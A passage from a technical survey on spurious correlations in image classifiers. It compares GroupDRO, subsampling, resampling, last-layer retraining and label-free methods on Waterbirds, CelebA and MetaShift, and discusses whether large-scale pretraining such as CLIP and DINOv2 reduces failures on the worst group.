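GroupDRO has the best average over the four datasets, at 80.5% compared with 78.8% for subsampling, but only because of MultiNLI. Over the other three, subsampling averages 82.2%, while GroupDRO and resampling both average 81.3%. The differences between these three methods were statistically significant only on MultiNLI, although five runs per method are too few to detect small differences. The settings that Idrissi and colleagues list for GroupDRO leave out the adjustment for group size, which had added almost 6 points on Waterbirds in the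 original experiments. A fully tuned GroupDRO might therefore keep a small lead on Waterbirds.

ERM did far better in Idrissi and colleagues' study than in most others, reaching 79.7% worst-group accuracy on CelebA compared with 47.8% in the original GroupDRO paper. Much of the apparent benefit of a special method can therefore come from a wider hyperparameter search guided by group labels. When Idrissi and colleagues instead chose models by average validation accuracy, worst-group accuracy fell by 10.4 points for subsampling, 14.9 for GroupDRO and 17.2 for resampling.

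Subsampling was also the fastest method to train and the easiest to tune. On Waterbirds it uses 224 of the 4,795 training images, and over the four datasets a typical pass through the data took 5 minutes, compared with 39 for GroupDRO. With a weak weight penalty and no early stopping, subsampling lost 1.5 points, while GroupDRO lost 10.3 and resampling 12. This agrees with the earlier argument that a model large enough to fit every example can cancel the effect of weighting examples but not of removing them.

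On MultiNLI, where GroupDRO led by 8.4 points, negation words are a weak shortcut because they appear in only a small part of the data. Subsampling discards more than 95% of the examples to remove this shortcut. Losing that data can't fully explain GroupDRO's lead, because resampling keeps all the data and did almost as badly. GroupDRO's ability to respond to differences in difficulty, noted earlier, probably matters too.

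### Refitting only the last layer

Balancing can also wait until after ordinary training, as in the experiment by Chaudhuri and colleagues described earlier. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, proposed a method called deep feature reweighting (DFR):

1. Train the whole network with ERM on all the training images, without group labels.
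2. Discard the last layer, which turns the features into a decision, and freeze the rest of the network.
3. Take held-out images with group labels, keep every image from the smallest group, and subsample the other groups to the same size.
4. Compute the frozen features $\phi(x)$ of these images and fit a new last layer to them.

For two classes, with labels $y_i = \pm 1$ and $n$ balanced images, the last step is a logistic regression:

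$$\min_{w,b}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\!\big(1+e^{-y_i(w\cdot\phi(x_i)+b)}\big) + \lambda\|w\|_1 .$$

The penalty $\|w\|_1$, the sum of the absolute values of the weights, sets many weights to exactly zero, which helps when there are more features than images. Kirichenko and colleagues repeat steps 3 and 4 with ten random balanced subsets and average the resulting weights. $\lambda$ is the only setting to tune in this stage.

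Suppose a network trained on the pet photographs computes one feature for shape and one for background, each $+1$ for "cat" and $-1$ for "dog", and its last layer adds the shape feature to twice the background feature. An outdoor cat then scores $1 - 2 = -1$, and the network predicts "dog". In a balanced set, the background is uncorrelated with the animal, so refitting the last layer on that set gives the background a weight near zero. The same cat then scores about $+1$, even though the features have not changed.

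DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA. Kirichenko and colleagues list GroupDRO results from earlier work of 91.4% and 88.9%, respectively. DFR needs group labels only for the validation set, but it also learns from the minority images in that set, which GroupDRO uses only for tuning. Part of DFR's advantage on Waterbirds may come from this extra data.

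### Do ERM features already contain the core feature?

DFR can work only if ordinary training produces features that describe the animal, not just the background. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by training networks on versions of Waterbirds with different correlations between bird and background, then replacing the test backgrounds with plain grey. The figures are worst-group accuracies in percent.

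| Training images | Usual test backgrounds | Grey test backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird in 50% | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4 | 94.0 |
| Grey backgrounds only | 75.2 | 95.5 |

Even the network trained without any birds on the wrong background classified birds on grey backgrounds almost as well as one trained only on grey backgrounds. It had learned features of the birds, but the background outweighed them.

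Those networks were pretrained on ImageNet, which already includes many birds. A second experiment used small networks and artificial images that each join two pictures. The upper half is a handwritten 0 or 1, the easy spurious feature. The lower half determines the label and, depending on the task, shows one of two harder digits, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck. When the halves always matched in training, accuracy on mismatched images was 0%. Refitting the last layer still recovered the harder digits and the clothes well, but not the vehicles, where the two halves differed most in difficulty. With 1% mismatched images in training, the refitted layer came close to the best achievable accuracy on all three tasks. The refitting used balanced held-out data, so minority images were scarce only in the first stage of training.

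Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, found that GroupDRO does not stay ahead of ERM after the last layer of both networks is refit, which suggests that GroupDRO does not learn better features. On Waterbirds, refitting raised ERM from 68.8% to 91.1%, while GroupDRO went from 90.6% to 90.0%. Across four image and two text datasets, specialized training never improved on ERM by more than 1 or 2 points after refitting. On most datasets, the best GroupDRO networks gained nothing from a new last layer, so their original one was already close to optimal.

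The same experiments help explain why GroupDRO depends on early stopping and strong regularization. GroupDRO networks that had trained for too long did badly on the worst group, but refitting the last layer restored much of their accuracy, so the networks had still retained the core features. With ERM on CelebA, training without a weight penalty gave the lowest worst-group accuracy before refitting and the highest after it. The penalty had improved how the last layer weighted the features without improving the features themselves.

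Waterbirds results overstate how much ERM training on the task contributes to the success of last-layer retraining. Izmailov and colleagues retrained only the last layer of an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and reached 88.2% worst-group accuracy. Also training the features on Waterbirds raised this only to 92.9%. On their other image datasets, training on the task improved the features more consistently.

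In SubpopBench, Yang and colleagues trained the network's features and the classifier on top separately, each either normally or with balanced data. They measured the change in worst-group accuracy relative to ERM, in percentage points, and averaged it over datasets with the same main type of shift.

| Main type of shift | Balancing the features | Balancing the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | −0.3 | +8.1 |
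| Class imbalance | −0.2 | +11.9 |
| Attribute imbalance | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| Unseen attributes | −0.4 | −0.4 |

Under spurious correlation, all of the gain came from the classifier. The benchmark's default condition has no group labels, so the balancing was probably by class, and the 8.1 points may understate what group balancing would add. Without group labels, DFR scored 89.0% on Waterbirds, 16 points above GroupDRO, but 73.7% on CelebA, compared with 88.3% when it had them. The Waterbirds score may be high because the validation set has a larger share of minority images than the training set, so balancing its classes also largely balances its groups.

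A new last layer cannot use information that the features lack or represent poorly. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to recognize objects by texture. On test images where shape and texture conflict, a standard ResNet-50 follows the shape in 21.4% of cases. Kirichenko and colleagues raised that share to 34.0% by refitting the last layer on images with their original textures removed. Training an entire network on such images gives 81.4%. On chest X-rays, Izmailov and colleagues found that DFR seldom improved networks that detect collapsed lungs. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) concludes from tests on medical data that DFR can help the worst group but leaves the classifier susceptible to spurious correlations.

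### When balancing fails during long training

Without group labels, the simplest remedy is to balance the classes. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, found that this can help at first and then stop working. They fine-tuned pretrained networks almost to zero loss, without early stopping, and compared three ways of balancing classes with ordinary training. On CelebA and CivilComments, where one class is six to eight times as large as the other, worst-group accuracy under resampling and reweighting fell sharply as training continued and ended no higher than without balancing.

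Memorization probably causes the collapse. When classes are balanced, each blond face in CelebA appears 5.7 times as often as each face with other hair. The network therefore trains repeatedly on the same 1,387 blond men and can memorize them individually, which does not help it classify new ones. Carefully tuned early stopping appears to prevent the collapse. The experiment balanced classes, but group resampling repeats the rarest images even more often.

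Subsampling the larger class avoids the repetition, but whether it helps depends on which class contains the small groups. CelebA's rarest group, blond men, belongs to the smaller class, so subsampling keeps all of them and raises their share of the data from 0.9% to 2.9%. In Waterbirds, one small group, landbirds on water, belongs to the larger class. Cutting the landbirds to the number of waterbirds leaves only about 56 of that group's 184 images, and worst-group accuracy falls. Idrissi and colleagues advise against subsampling by class because it did badly in their tests, but LaBonte and colleagues found it the best of the class-balancing methods on CelebA.

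They also propose a compromise that first subsamples the larger class to, for example, twice the size of the smaller one, then resamples to correct the remaining imbalance. It reached 81.1% on Waterbirds and was the best of their methods there and on CivilComments. The best ratio varies by dataset, but on all three datasets, worst-class accuracy selected the same ratio as group labels did.

### What remains at a minority share of 1%

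The downside of balancing grows quickly as the minority shrinks. The table shows this for the 1,700 training pictures of the MetaShift experiment, with the minority split evenly between outdoor cats and indoor dogs.

| Minority share $p$ | Pictures in the smallest group | Pictures left after subsampling | Appearances of each minority picture per pass, with resampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 102 | 408 | 4 |
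| 6% | 51 | 204 | 8 |
| 1% | 8 | 32 | About 50 |

Subsampling keeps about $2p$ of the data, so at $p = 1\%$ it discards 98% of the pictures. A network trained on the remaining 32 would depend almost entirely on its pretraining. Resampling keeps more variety among the majority, but after ten passes the network has trained on each minority picture about 500 times, which is when memorization is most likely.

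DFR has the advantage of learning its features from all 1,700 pictures, but its last layer still needs a balanced set. A ResNet-18 computes 512 features per image, so with only 32 images, many last layers can fit every label, including some that rely on the background combined with incidental details. A held-out set with the same mix does not solve this, because only one picture in 200 shows an outdoor cat, and finding 50 of them takes about 10,000 pictures. When minority pictures are this rare, deliberately collecting them probably helps more than changing the training method.

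### Is exact balance the best target?

The correlation can disappear even when the groups differ in size. In a dataset of 450 indoor cats, 450 indoor dogs, 50 outdoor cats and 50 outdoor dogs, outdoor pictures are rare, but the background does not predict the animal, so with enough data the best classifier ignores it.

*Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies this question in a model where a core feature and a spurious feature each follow a normal distribution. For each of 117,649 mixes of the four groups, the paper finds the linear classifier with the highest accuracy on that mix and calculates its accuracy on balanced data. When the two features are equally clear, training on balanced groups gives 92.1%. No other mix can do better in this model, because training on balanced groups already gives the best linear classifier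 for balanced test data. But one tenth of the mixes reach at least 91.8%.

They then trained networks on 343 mixes of each of four datasets, including versions of Waterbirds and CelebA. Many unbalanced mixes performed as well as the balanced one, and some performed better, though the best of 343 noisy results will usually exceed a typical one by chance.

The model can also be used to find the direction in which changing the mix raises estimated accuracy fastest. From three starting mixes, following this direction improved accuracy faster than moving straight toward balance. Pan and colleagues chose those three because the model predicted a large advantage, so the average benefit is probably smaller. In one of the three cases, worst-group accuracy was 36.6% after resampling to exact balance and 54.1% after resampling to the mix selected using the model. Their matching comparison for subsampling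 contains an error, because it lists a worst-group accuracy of 83.7%, which can't be higher than the 77.7% average over the groups.

The theory assumes that the classifier is optimal for its training mix, and using it requires an estimate of how clearly a network can distinguish each feature. This makes it more useful for deciding which images to collect than for arguing against balancing a fixed dataset.

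### Finding the minority without group labels

Some methods infer which training images break the pattern. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, use the mistakes of a first network. If ERM learns the background first, a network that stops training early should misclassify mainly minority images. The method has three steps:

1. Train a network with ERM for a limited number of passes $T$.
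2. Collect the training images it misclassifies in an error set $E$.
3. Train a second network from the start, counting each image in $E$ $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ times:

$$\min_\theta\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big).$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the second network, and the count $c_i$ is $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ for images in $E$ and 1 for all others.

Liu and colleagues report how common each Waterbirds group is in the error set, so we can calculate approximate counts. The last column shows the effect of $\lambda_{\text{up}} = 20$.

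| Group | Training images | In the error set | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 49 | 990 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 69 | 1,500 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 136 | 3,640 |
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 4 | 3,570 |

Just Train Twice is partly a way of balancing classes. It raises the minority share from 5% to about 26% and makes the two classes almost equal in size. More than half of the error set consists of waterbirds on water, which fit the correlation but belong to the rarer class. Removing them lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%.

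In the original experiments it raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 86.7% on Waterbirds and from 47.2% to 81.1% on CelebA. The gain depends on using group labels in the validation set to choose $T$, $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ and the other settings. When Liu and colleagues tuned for average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy was only 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA. On Waterbirds, tuning with 119 labelled validation images was enough to reach 86.9%, but half as many gave 76.0%.

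Later comparisons found much less benefit from Just Train Twice. When Idrissi and colleagues searched hyperparameters thoroughly, it scored 85.6% on Waterbirds, compared with 85.5% for ERM, and was 4 points behind ERM on CelebA. When Yang and colleagues tested it in SubpopBench without group labels, it was 2 points ahead of ERM on Waterbirds and 9 points behind on CelebA.

The method also becomes less precise as the minority shrinks. At $p = 1\%$, if the first network misclassifies all 17 minority pictures and 5% of the other 1,683, the error set has 101 pictures, and only 17% of them are from the minority. No value of $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ can raise the minority's weighted share above 17%. If the first network trains for too long, it memorizes the 17 pictures and they drop out of the error set.

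More recent methods combine the search for difficult images with a refitted last layer. *HSFM* (Yazdan Parast, Islam and colleagues, 2026) freezes an ERM network and selects the validation images with the highest loss in each class. It then adjusts the stored features of a class-balanced set of training images until a last layer trained on those features does better on the selected validation images. The procedure uses no group labels and takes a few minutes on one graphics processor. On tasks such as telling similar car models apart, it matched or beat a network trained fully with ERM in some cases, while DFR did not improve as much. However, difficult images are not always minority images, because blur or a wrong label can also cause a high loss.

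*ProME*, which combines an IRM penalty with a refitted last layer, forms its domains by splitting the training images into two equal halves according to how strongly their features support the recorded label. If the minority has the weakest support, it all falls in one half, but it makes up at most $2p$ of that half. ProME's worst-group accuracy averaged 87.0% over Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, compared with 83.9% for the best earlier method with the same access to labels, GSR (2025), which weights examples by their estimated influence. The table compares four methods by the labels they use and their published worst-group accuracies in percent.

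| Method | Group labels for training images | Use of group labels in the validation set | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GroupDRO | Yes | Tuning | 91.4 | 88.9 |
| Just Train Twice | No | Tuning | 86.7 | 81.1 |
| DFR | No | Tuning and fitting the last layer | 92.9 | 88.3 |
| ProME | No | Tuning and fitting the last layer | 93.1 | 89.3 |

ProME scores 0.2 points higher than DFR on Waterbirds and 1.0 higher on CelebA, but the scores come from separate studies with different protocols. ProME's own controlled tests suggest that most of the gain comes from refitting the last layer. One test compared domains inferred from the network being trained with domains inferred from a separate, frozen network. Before the last layer was refitted, worst-group accuracy was 78.9% with domains from the network being trained and 69.0% with domains from the frozen one. After refitting, the scores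 were 90.3% and 90.6%.

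## Do the findings hold for models with large-scale pretraining?

Pretraining on more images usually raises worst-group accuracy but does not eliminate the failure on the worst group. GroupDRO still outperforms ERM in most tests on models with large-scale pretraining. How IRM and CDANN would rank is unknown because nobody seems to have published a comparison of all five methods on such a model.

### From ImageNet to Instagram

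In an early study of this question, *An Empirical Study on Distribution Shift Robustness*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2022) trained 1,330 models from seven pretrained networks. Some were ResNet-50s and others were vision transformers (ViTs), which split an image into patches and learn how the patches relate. Four had learned from labelled images, either the 1.3 million in ImageNet-1K or the 14.2 million in ImageNet-21K. The other three were self-supervised: they had learned from ImageNet-1K without its labels. MoCo learns to match different views of the same image, and MAE learns to fill in hidden patches. The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds in percent.

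| Pretraining | Network | ERM | GroupDRO | CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K, labels | ResNet-50 | 80.7 | 87.6 | 79.4 |
| ImageNet-21K, labels | ResNet-50 | 82.9 | 86.6 | 83.2 |
| ImageNet-1K, labels | ViT | 76.3 | 87.0 | 81.4 |
| ImageNet-21K, labels | ViT | 88.5 | 92.6 | 86.5 |
| ImageNet-1K, MoCo | ResNet-50 | 82.5 | 88.1 | 83.2 |
| ImageNet-1K, MoCo | ViT | 84.7 | 86.7 | 83.3 |
| ImageNet-1K, MAE | ViT | 81.7 | 87.4 | 80.0 |

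GroupDRO beat ERM with all seven networks, by 5.5 points on average, while CORAL and ERM were about equal. Pretraining on the larger ImageNet helped the ViT much more than the ResNet, and it narrowed GroupDRO's lead on the ViT from 10.7 points to 4.1.

ERM here sampled equally from every group, so the comparison is effectively between GroupDRO and group balancing. GroupDRO's lead may be partly due to tuning, since Idrissi and colleagues reached 87.6% on Waterbirds with group resampling. ERM also improved to an average of 86.3% when Liu and colleagues trained it with a group-aware version of mixup, which blends images. In their summary, they attribute the study's best Waterbirds score, 92.6%, to ERM, but their detailed results list it under GroupDRO.

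On satellite images grouped by world region, the choice of method made little difference to worst-region accuracy, which averaged 36.6% for ERM, 36.9% for GroupDRO and 37.1% for CORAL across the seven networks. Liu and colleagues found CORAL more useful for domain generalization on large datasets such as DomainNet. They report IRM only with the default ResNet-50, where it scored 67.4% on Waterbirds, and did not test CDANN.

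In SubpopBench, Yang and colleagues compared ImageNet pretraining with SWAG, a model trained to predict the hashtags on Instagram photographs. Worst-group accuracy rose consistently from ImageNet-1K to ImageNet-21K to SWAG. Pretraining with labels also usually beat self-supervised pretraining. In the Waterbirds results above, however, self-supervised pretraining did better under ERM, and the two kinds of pretraining scored about the same under GroupDRO.

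### When pretraining should not help

Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, argue that pretraining helps a model handle conditions missing from its training data, but does not correct a bias within those data. Their theory concerns a linear classifier with logistic loss. Suppose the pet photographs have three features, for shape, background and darkness, and that every training picture shows daylight, so the darkness feature is always zero. As in the analysis by Zhai and colleagues, gradient steps only add combinations of the training inputs, so they never change the weight on darkness. That weight keeps its pretrained value, which can make the difference on pictures taken at night. The training data do contain the background feature, however, and training moves its weight to the same final value from any starting point. In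 general, the final weights are

$$\hat w = w^*_{\text{train}} + \text{proj}_{\perp}(w_{\text{pretrained}}),$$

where $w^*_{\text{train}}$ depends only on the training data and the second term is the part of the pretrained weights that is perpendicular to every training input.

The proof assumes that the loss has a minimum and that training reaches it. A deep network fine-tuned for a few passes may keep much more of what it learned in pretraining, so the question has to be tested experimentally. Cohen-Wang and colleagues modified ImageNet in several ways and fine-tuned two pretrained models, including CLIP, which was pretrained to match web images with their captions. Pretraining gave almost no extra robustness when the training images had a tint correlated with the label and the test images did not. It helped substantially when the tint appeared only in the test images, or when the test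 images were upside down.

These results are compatible with the gains in SubpopBench because the two studies measure different things. Cohen-Wang and colleagues measure *effective robustness*: they plot accuracy under the shift against ordinary accuracy for models trained from scratch, fit a line, and measure how far a pretrained model lies above it. Suppose models trained from scratch with 90% average accuracy typically score 50% on the worst group, and those with 94% score 65%. A pretrained model that scores 94% and 65% is 15 points better on the worst group than the weaker models, but its effective robustness is zero. Pretraining has made it a better classifier overall, but it still depends on the shortcut about as much as its accuracy would predict.

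On CelebA, a CLIP model fine-tuned on the full training set had very little effective robustness. Cohen-Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned it on just 64 images. Half were photographs of women, and the other half were edited copies in which only the hair colour had changed, so gender and age could not predict the label. The resulting model had high accuracy and high effective robustness. Models trained from scratch needed many more such images to reach similar accuracy. Pretraining therefore made a small unbiased dataset useful, which matters when such images are expensive to collect.

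Pretraining and last-layer retraining can also complement each other. On the satellite images, each gave some effective robustness, and combining them gave the most. The two methods mostly corrected different images.

### CLIP on birds, faces and pets

CLIP can classify images without any training on the task, which is called *zero-shot* classification. It has one network for images and another for text, and it chooses the description, such as "a photo of a cat", whose features are closest to those of the image. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) compares zero-shot classification with linear classifiers trained on CLIP's frozen image features. These are the worst-group accuracies in percent for a ResNet-50 and a larger vision transformer, ViT-L.

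| CLIP model | Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Zero-shot | 54.2 | 55.0 | 86.2 |
| | ERM | 7.9 | 11.9 | 75.4 |
| | GroupDRO | 75.1 | 84.1 | 83.2 |
| ViT-L | Zero-shot | 26.5 | 27.0 | 93.2 |
| | ERM | 65.9 | 28.3 | 84.6 |
| | GroupDRO | 90.8 | 88.3 | 93.9 |

CLIP was pretrained on about 400 million pairs of images and text. But when a linear classifier was trained with ERM on its frozen features, even the larger CLIP model did no better on Waterbirds and CelebA than many ImageNet-pretrained ResNets. In four of the six cases, training on the biased data this way gave lower worst-group accuracy than using no task data. GroupDRO beat ERM in all six, by 8 to 72 points. The setup may favour GroupDRO, because a linear classifier on frozen features is less able than a full network to memorize the minority images.

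GroupDRO was still not the best use of group labels on the ResNet-50. Zhu and colleagues also trained a linear classifier to predict the group $g$ instead of the class, with the loss

$$-\ln \frac{\exp(h_g + \tau \ln \beta_g)}{\sum_{g'} \exp(h_{g'} + \tau \ln \beta_{g'})},$$

where $h_g$ is the classifier's score for group $g$, $\beta_g$ is the group's share of the training data and $\tau$ is close to 1. In the pet example with 450 indoor cats and 50 outdoor ones, the added term gives indoor cats a head start of $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$ during training. The scores $h$ then need not reflect how common each group is. After training, adding up the weights for the groups in each class gives a cat-or-dog classifier that treats the groups as equally common. With true group labels, this reached 86.8% on Waterbirds, 91.5% on CelebA and 91.3% on MetaShift, which is 7 to 12 points above GroupDRO. Correcting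 for group size was again enough, as it was for most ImageNet-pretrained networks.

Their full method, PPA, does nearly as well without group labels in training. It removes from the image features the directions that match the class names, so a classifier trained on what remains must rely more on the background. PPA then uses that classifier's mistakes to estimate which images belong to minority groups. With the ResNet-50, PPA scored 84.3%, 91.1% and 90.8% on the three datasets, although Zhu and colleagues used group labels in the validation set to choose the models.

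Zero-shot CLIP never uses the Waterbirds or CelebA training sets, so bias in those sets cannot explain its low scores. CLIP may have learned from web captions to associate "waterbird" with water. The scores also depend on the wording of the descriptions. Adding the person's gender raised ViT-L's worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 27.0% to 66.9%.

Changing CLIP's features can help too. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) splits the features of each image into 50 components and removes those that represent backgrounds. This raised zero-shot worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 22.6% without retraining, so the features already described the birds but the background interfered.

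### Do larger image-text models do better?

*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 public CLIP-type models zero-shot, without applying any of the five methods. It used CelebA and UrbanCars. UrbanCars is an artificial dataset in which a city or country car appears with two spurious attributes, a background and a second object such as a traffic light or a cow. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means the larger model or pretraining dataset always goes with the higher score and 0 means no relationship.

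| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst group | UrbanCars worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of pretraining data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Larger models were better at ordinary recognition but not at classifying the worst group in UrbanCars. Three models with ImageNet accuracies between 83% and 85% had worst-group accuracies of 31.2%, 73.6% and 86.4% on UrbanCars. The 86.4% came from a SigLIP model that also scored 89.2% on CelebA, so high scores are possible without special training.

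The correlations don't isolate the effect of model size, because the models also differ in other ways. When Sarridis and colleagues compared models that differed only in size, the larger model was on average 4.2 points worse on UrbanCars. But the 26 comparisons come from only 11 sets of models, and they split almost evenly between gains and losses. They are better evidence that size gives no reliable benefit than that it does harm.

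Sarridis and colleagues also attribute a 25-point difference on UrbanCars to careful selection of the pretraining data. Models trained on the selected dataset DFNDR-2B averaged 78.7%, compared with 54.1% for those trained on the unfiltered CommonCrawl-2.5B. However, these models also differ in architecture. In another comparison from the same study, models trained on the filtered DataComp-1B and the unfiltered CommonPool-1B both averaged 62.0% on UrbanCars, but on CelebA those trained on the filtered data averaged 81.1%, compared with 52.7% for the others.

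*From What to How* (2025) reports that larger CLIP models were consistently better at telling true examples of a class from images that contain only something associated with it, and that CLIP was more robust to such distractors than ordinary linear classifiers. This test is quite different from UrbanCars, where the right object is present but its surroundings are associated with the wrong class.

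Some errors on images with unusual backgrounds have other causes, so balancing backgrounds would not fix them. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) re-examined CounterAnimals, a benchmark on which CLIP's lower accuracy had seemed to come mainly from backgrounds. By masking parts of the images, it traced the errors to other causes, including unusual viewpoints, the animal's size in the picture and confusion between similar species.

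### Self-supervised vision models

The DINO models are pretrained on images without labels or captions. Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2025), in *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations*, found that ordinary fine-tuning of DINOv2 reached a worst-group accuracy of 95.8% on Waterbirds and 76.8% on a version of MetaShift with only indoor test pictures. They list 90.6% and 66.0% for GroupDRO on a ResNet-50. A vision transformer of the same size pretrained on ImageNet did not beat the earlier methods, so the type of network alone does not explain the improvement. The researchers did not apply GroupDRO to DINOv2.

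Waterbirds may make DINOv2 look better than it is. *$A^2$* (2026) points out that the birds tend to be in the centre of the image. A small DINOv2 model scored 72.7% on the worst group with the whole image, 78.7% with a centre crop and 32.4% with random crops. A model about 50 times as large scored 94.9% with the centre crop, so size helped a great deal, but the crop had already removed much of the background.

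Aniraj and colleagues also tested the models on ImageNet-9, which replaces the backgrounds of ImageNet photographs. DINOv2 lost 6.0 points of accuracy when the new background came from a random class instead of the object's own class, while a network of the same size trained with labels lost 4.6. By this measure, self-supervised pretraining did not reduce dependence on the background.

Gardès, Yi and colleagues (2026) come closest to comparing the five methods on a recent model. In *Who Needs Labels?*, they fine-tuned DINOv3 with GroupDRO, CORAL and DANN (CDANN's predecessor), but not with IRM or CDANN. The table's satellite column gives accuracy in the worst region. The wildlife column gives the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged over species on pictures from new cameras. Both tests involve new conditions as well as changed proportions.

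| Method | Satellite images | Wildlife cameras |
|---|---|---|
| ERM, whole network | 40.5 | 43.4 |
| GroupDRO | 46.4 | 26.1 |
| CORAL | 45.9 | 38.5 |
| DANN | 46.2 | 38.5 |
| Frozen DINOv3 with a small classifier | 45.0 | 51.4 |

On the satellite images, the three alternatives beat ERM by 5 to 6 points, but they were only about 1 point better than freezing DINOv3 and training a small classifier on its features. On the wildlife images, all three did worse than ERM, and ERM did worse than the frozen model. Fine-tuning on a narrow dataset can thus damage good general features, and none of these methods prevented this.

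CORAL and DANN had an advantage over the other methods because they also trained on unlabelled test images. Gardès and colleagues don't report how much these baselines varied between runs, so the small differences among the three on the satellite images mean little. Their own method, FINO, scored 53.3% and 52.9%. It continues self-supervised training using the records that come with the images. For satellite images, it encourages features that reveal the subregion and uses the same adversarial idea as DANN to discourage those that reveal the year.

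### Multimodal language models

Multimodal language models answer written questions about images. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 of them on 1,364 multiple-choice questions covering 124 types of spurious correlation, and the best model answered 37.1% correctly. That score is not comparable to a worst-group accuracy, because the questions were developed from mistakes by one such model, GPT-4o, which made them hard by design, and they leave out the ordinary cases that a majority group would supply.

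Fine-tuning on artificial examples of many spurious correlations raised accuracy to 78.4%, including on types of correlation that were not in the fine-tuning data. The gain came from adding data that break many patterns. The study does not test whether GroupDRO or the other methods would help models with large-scale pretraining.

### Better features or familiar combinations?

Large-scale pretraining could raise worst-group accuracy in two ways. It could give the model better core features, so that it recognizes a cat from its shape in any setting. Or the pretraining data could already contain many outdoor cats, so that the minority group in the fine-tuning data is not rare across all the data the model has trained on.

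Most of the results fit both explanations. CLIP may have been able to learn hair colour from 64 pictures of women and apply it to men because it had a good general feature for hair, or because it had already learned from many pictures of blond men. Zero-shot ViT-L scored 93.2% on the worst group in MetaShift but 26.5% in Waterbirds. This gap favours the second explanation, because outdoor cats and indoor dogs are common in web photographs and ducks pasted onto forests are not. But "cat" and "dog" are also much more natural descriptions than "waterbird" and "landbird", which could explain the gap too.

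On UrbanCars, the correlation between model size and accuracy was 0.52 when both the background and the second object fitted the car, but only 0.16 when both contradicted it. Larger models therefore seem to gain partly by using context better. The correlation between the amount of pretraining data and accuracy was about 0.54 in both cases. We would expect this if large collections include more unusual combinations, though more data could also improve the core features.

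In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) studied CLIP-type models on DomainBed, where the test domains are supposed to be new. They searched LAION-400M, a public collection of web images used for pretraining, for the closest match to each test image and found evidence that it contained the test domains. Similarity to a pretraining image was only a weak predictor of accuracy after fine-tuning. A much better predictor was how closely the model had matched the image with its correct label before fine-tuning. Accuracy ranged from almost zero for the worst-matched images to nearly perfect for the best-matched ones.

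Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods mostly preserve what the model learned in pretraining and add little on images it did not learn well. However, a poor match does not prove that similar images were missing from pretraining. The image may be blurred, ambiguous or wrongly labelled, which would make it hard for any method.

The same overlap is possible in the standard tests of spurious correlation. Waterbirds, CelebA and MetaShift all use photographs that were public before CLIP appeared, so CLIP's training data may include some of the originals, possibly with captions that name the animal. These could be the test images themselves for MetaShift and CelebA, but for Waterbirds they would be the bird photographs from before Sagawa and colleagues pasted the birds onto new backgrounds. None of the studies above measured this overlap for the three datasets. They also didn't pretrain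 two models on equally large collections, one with the rare combinations and one without, which would separate the two explanations.
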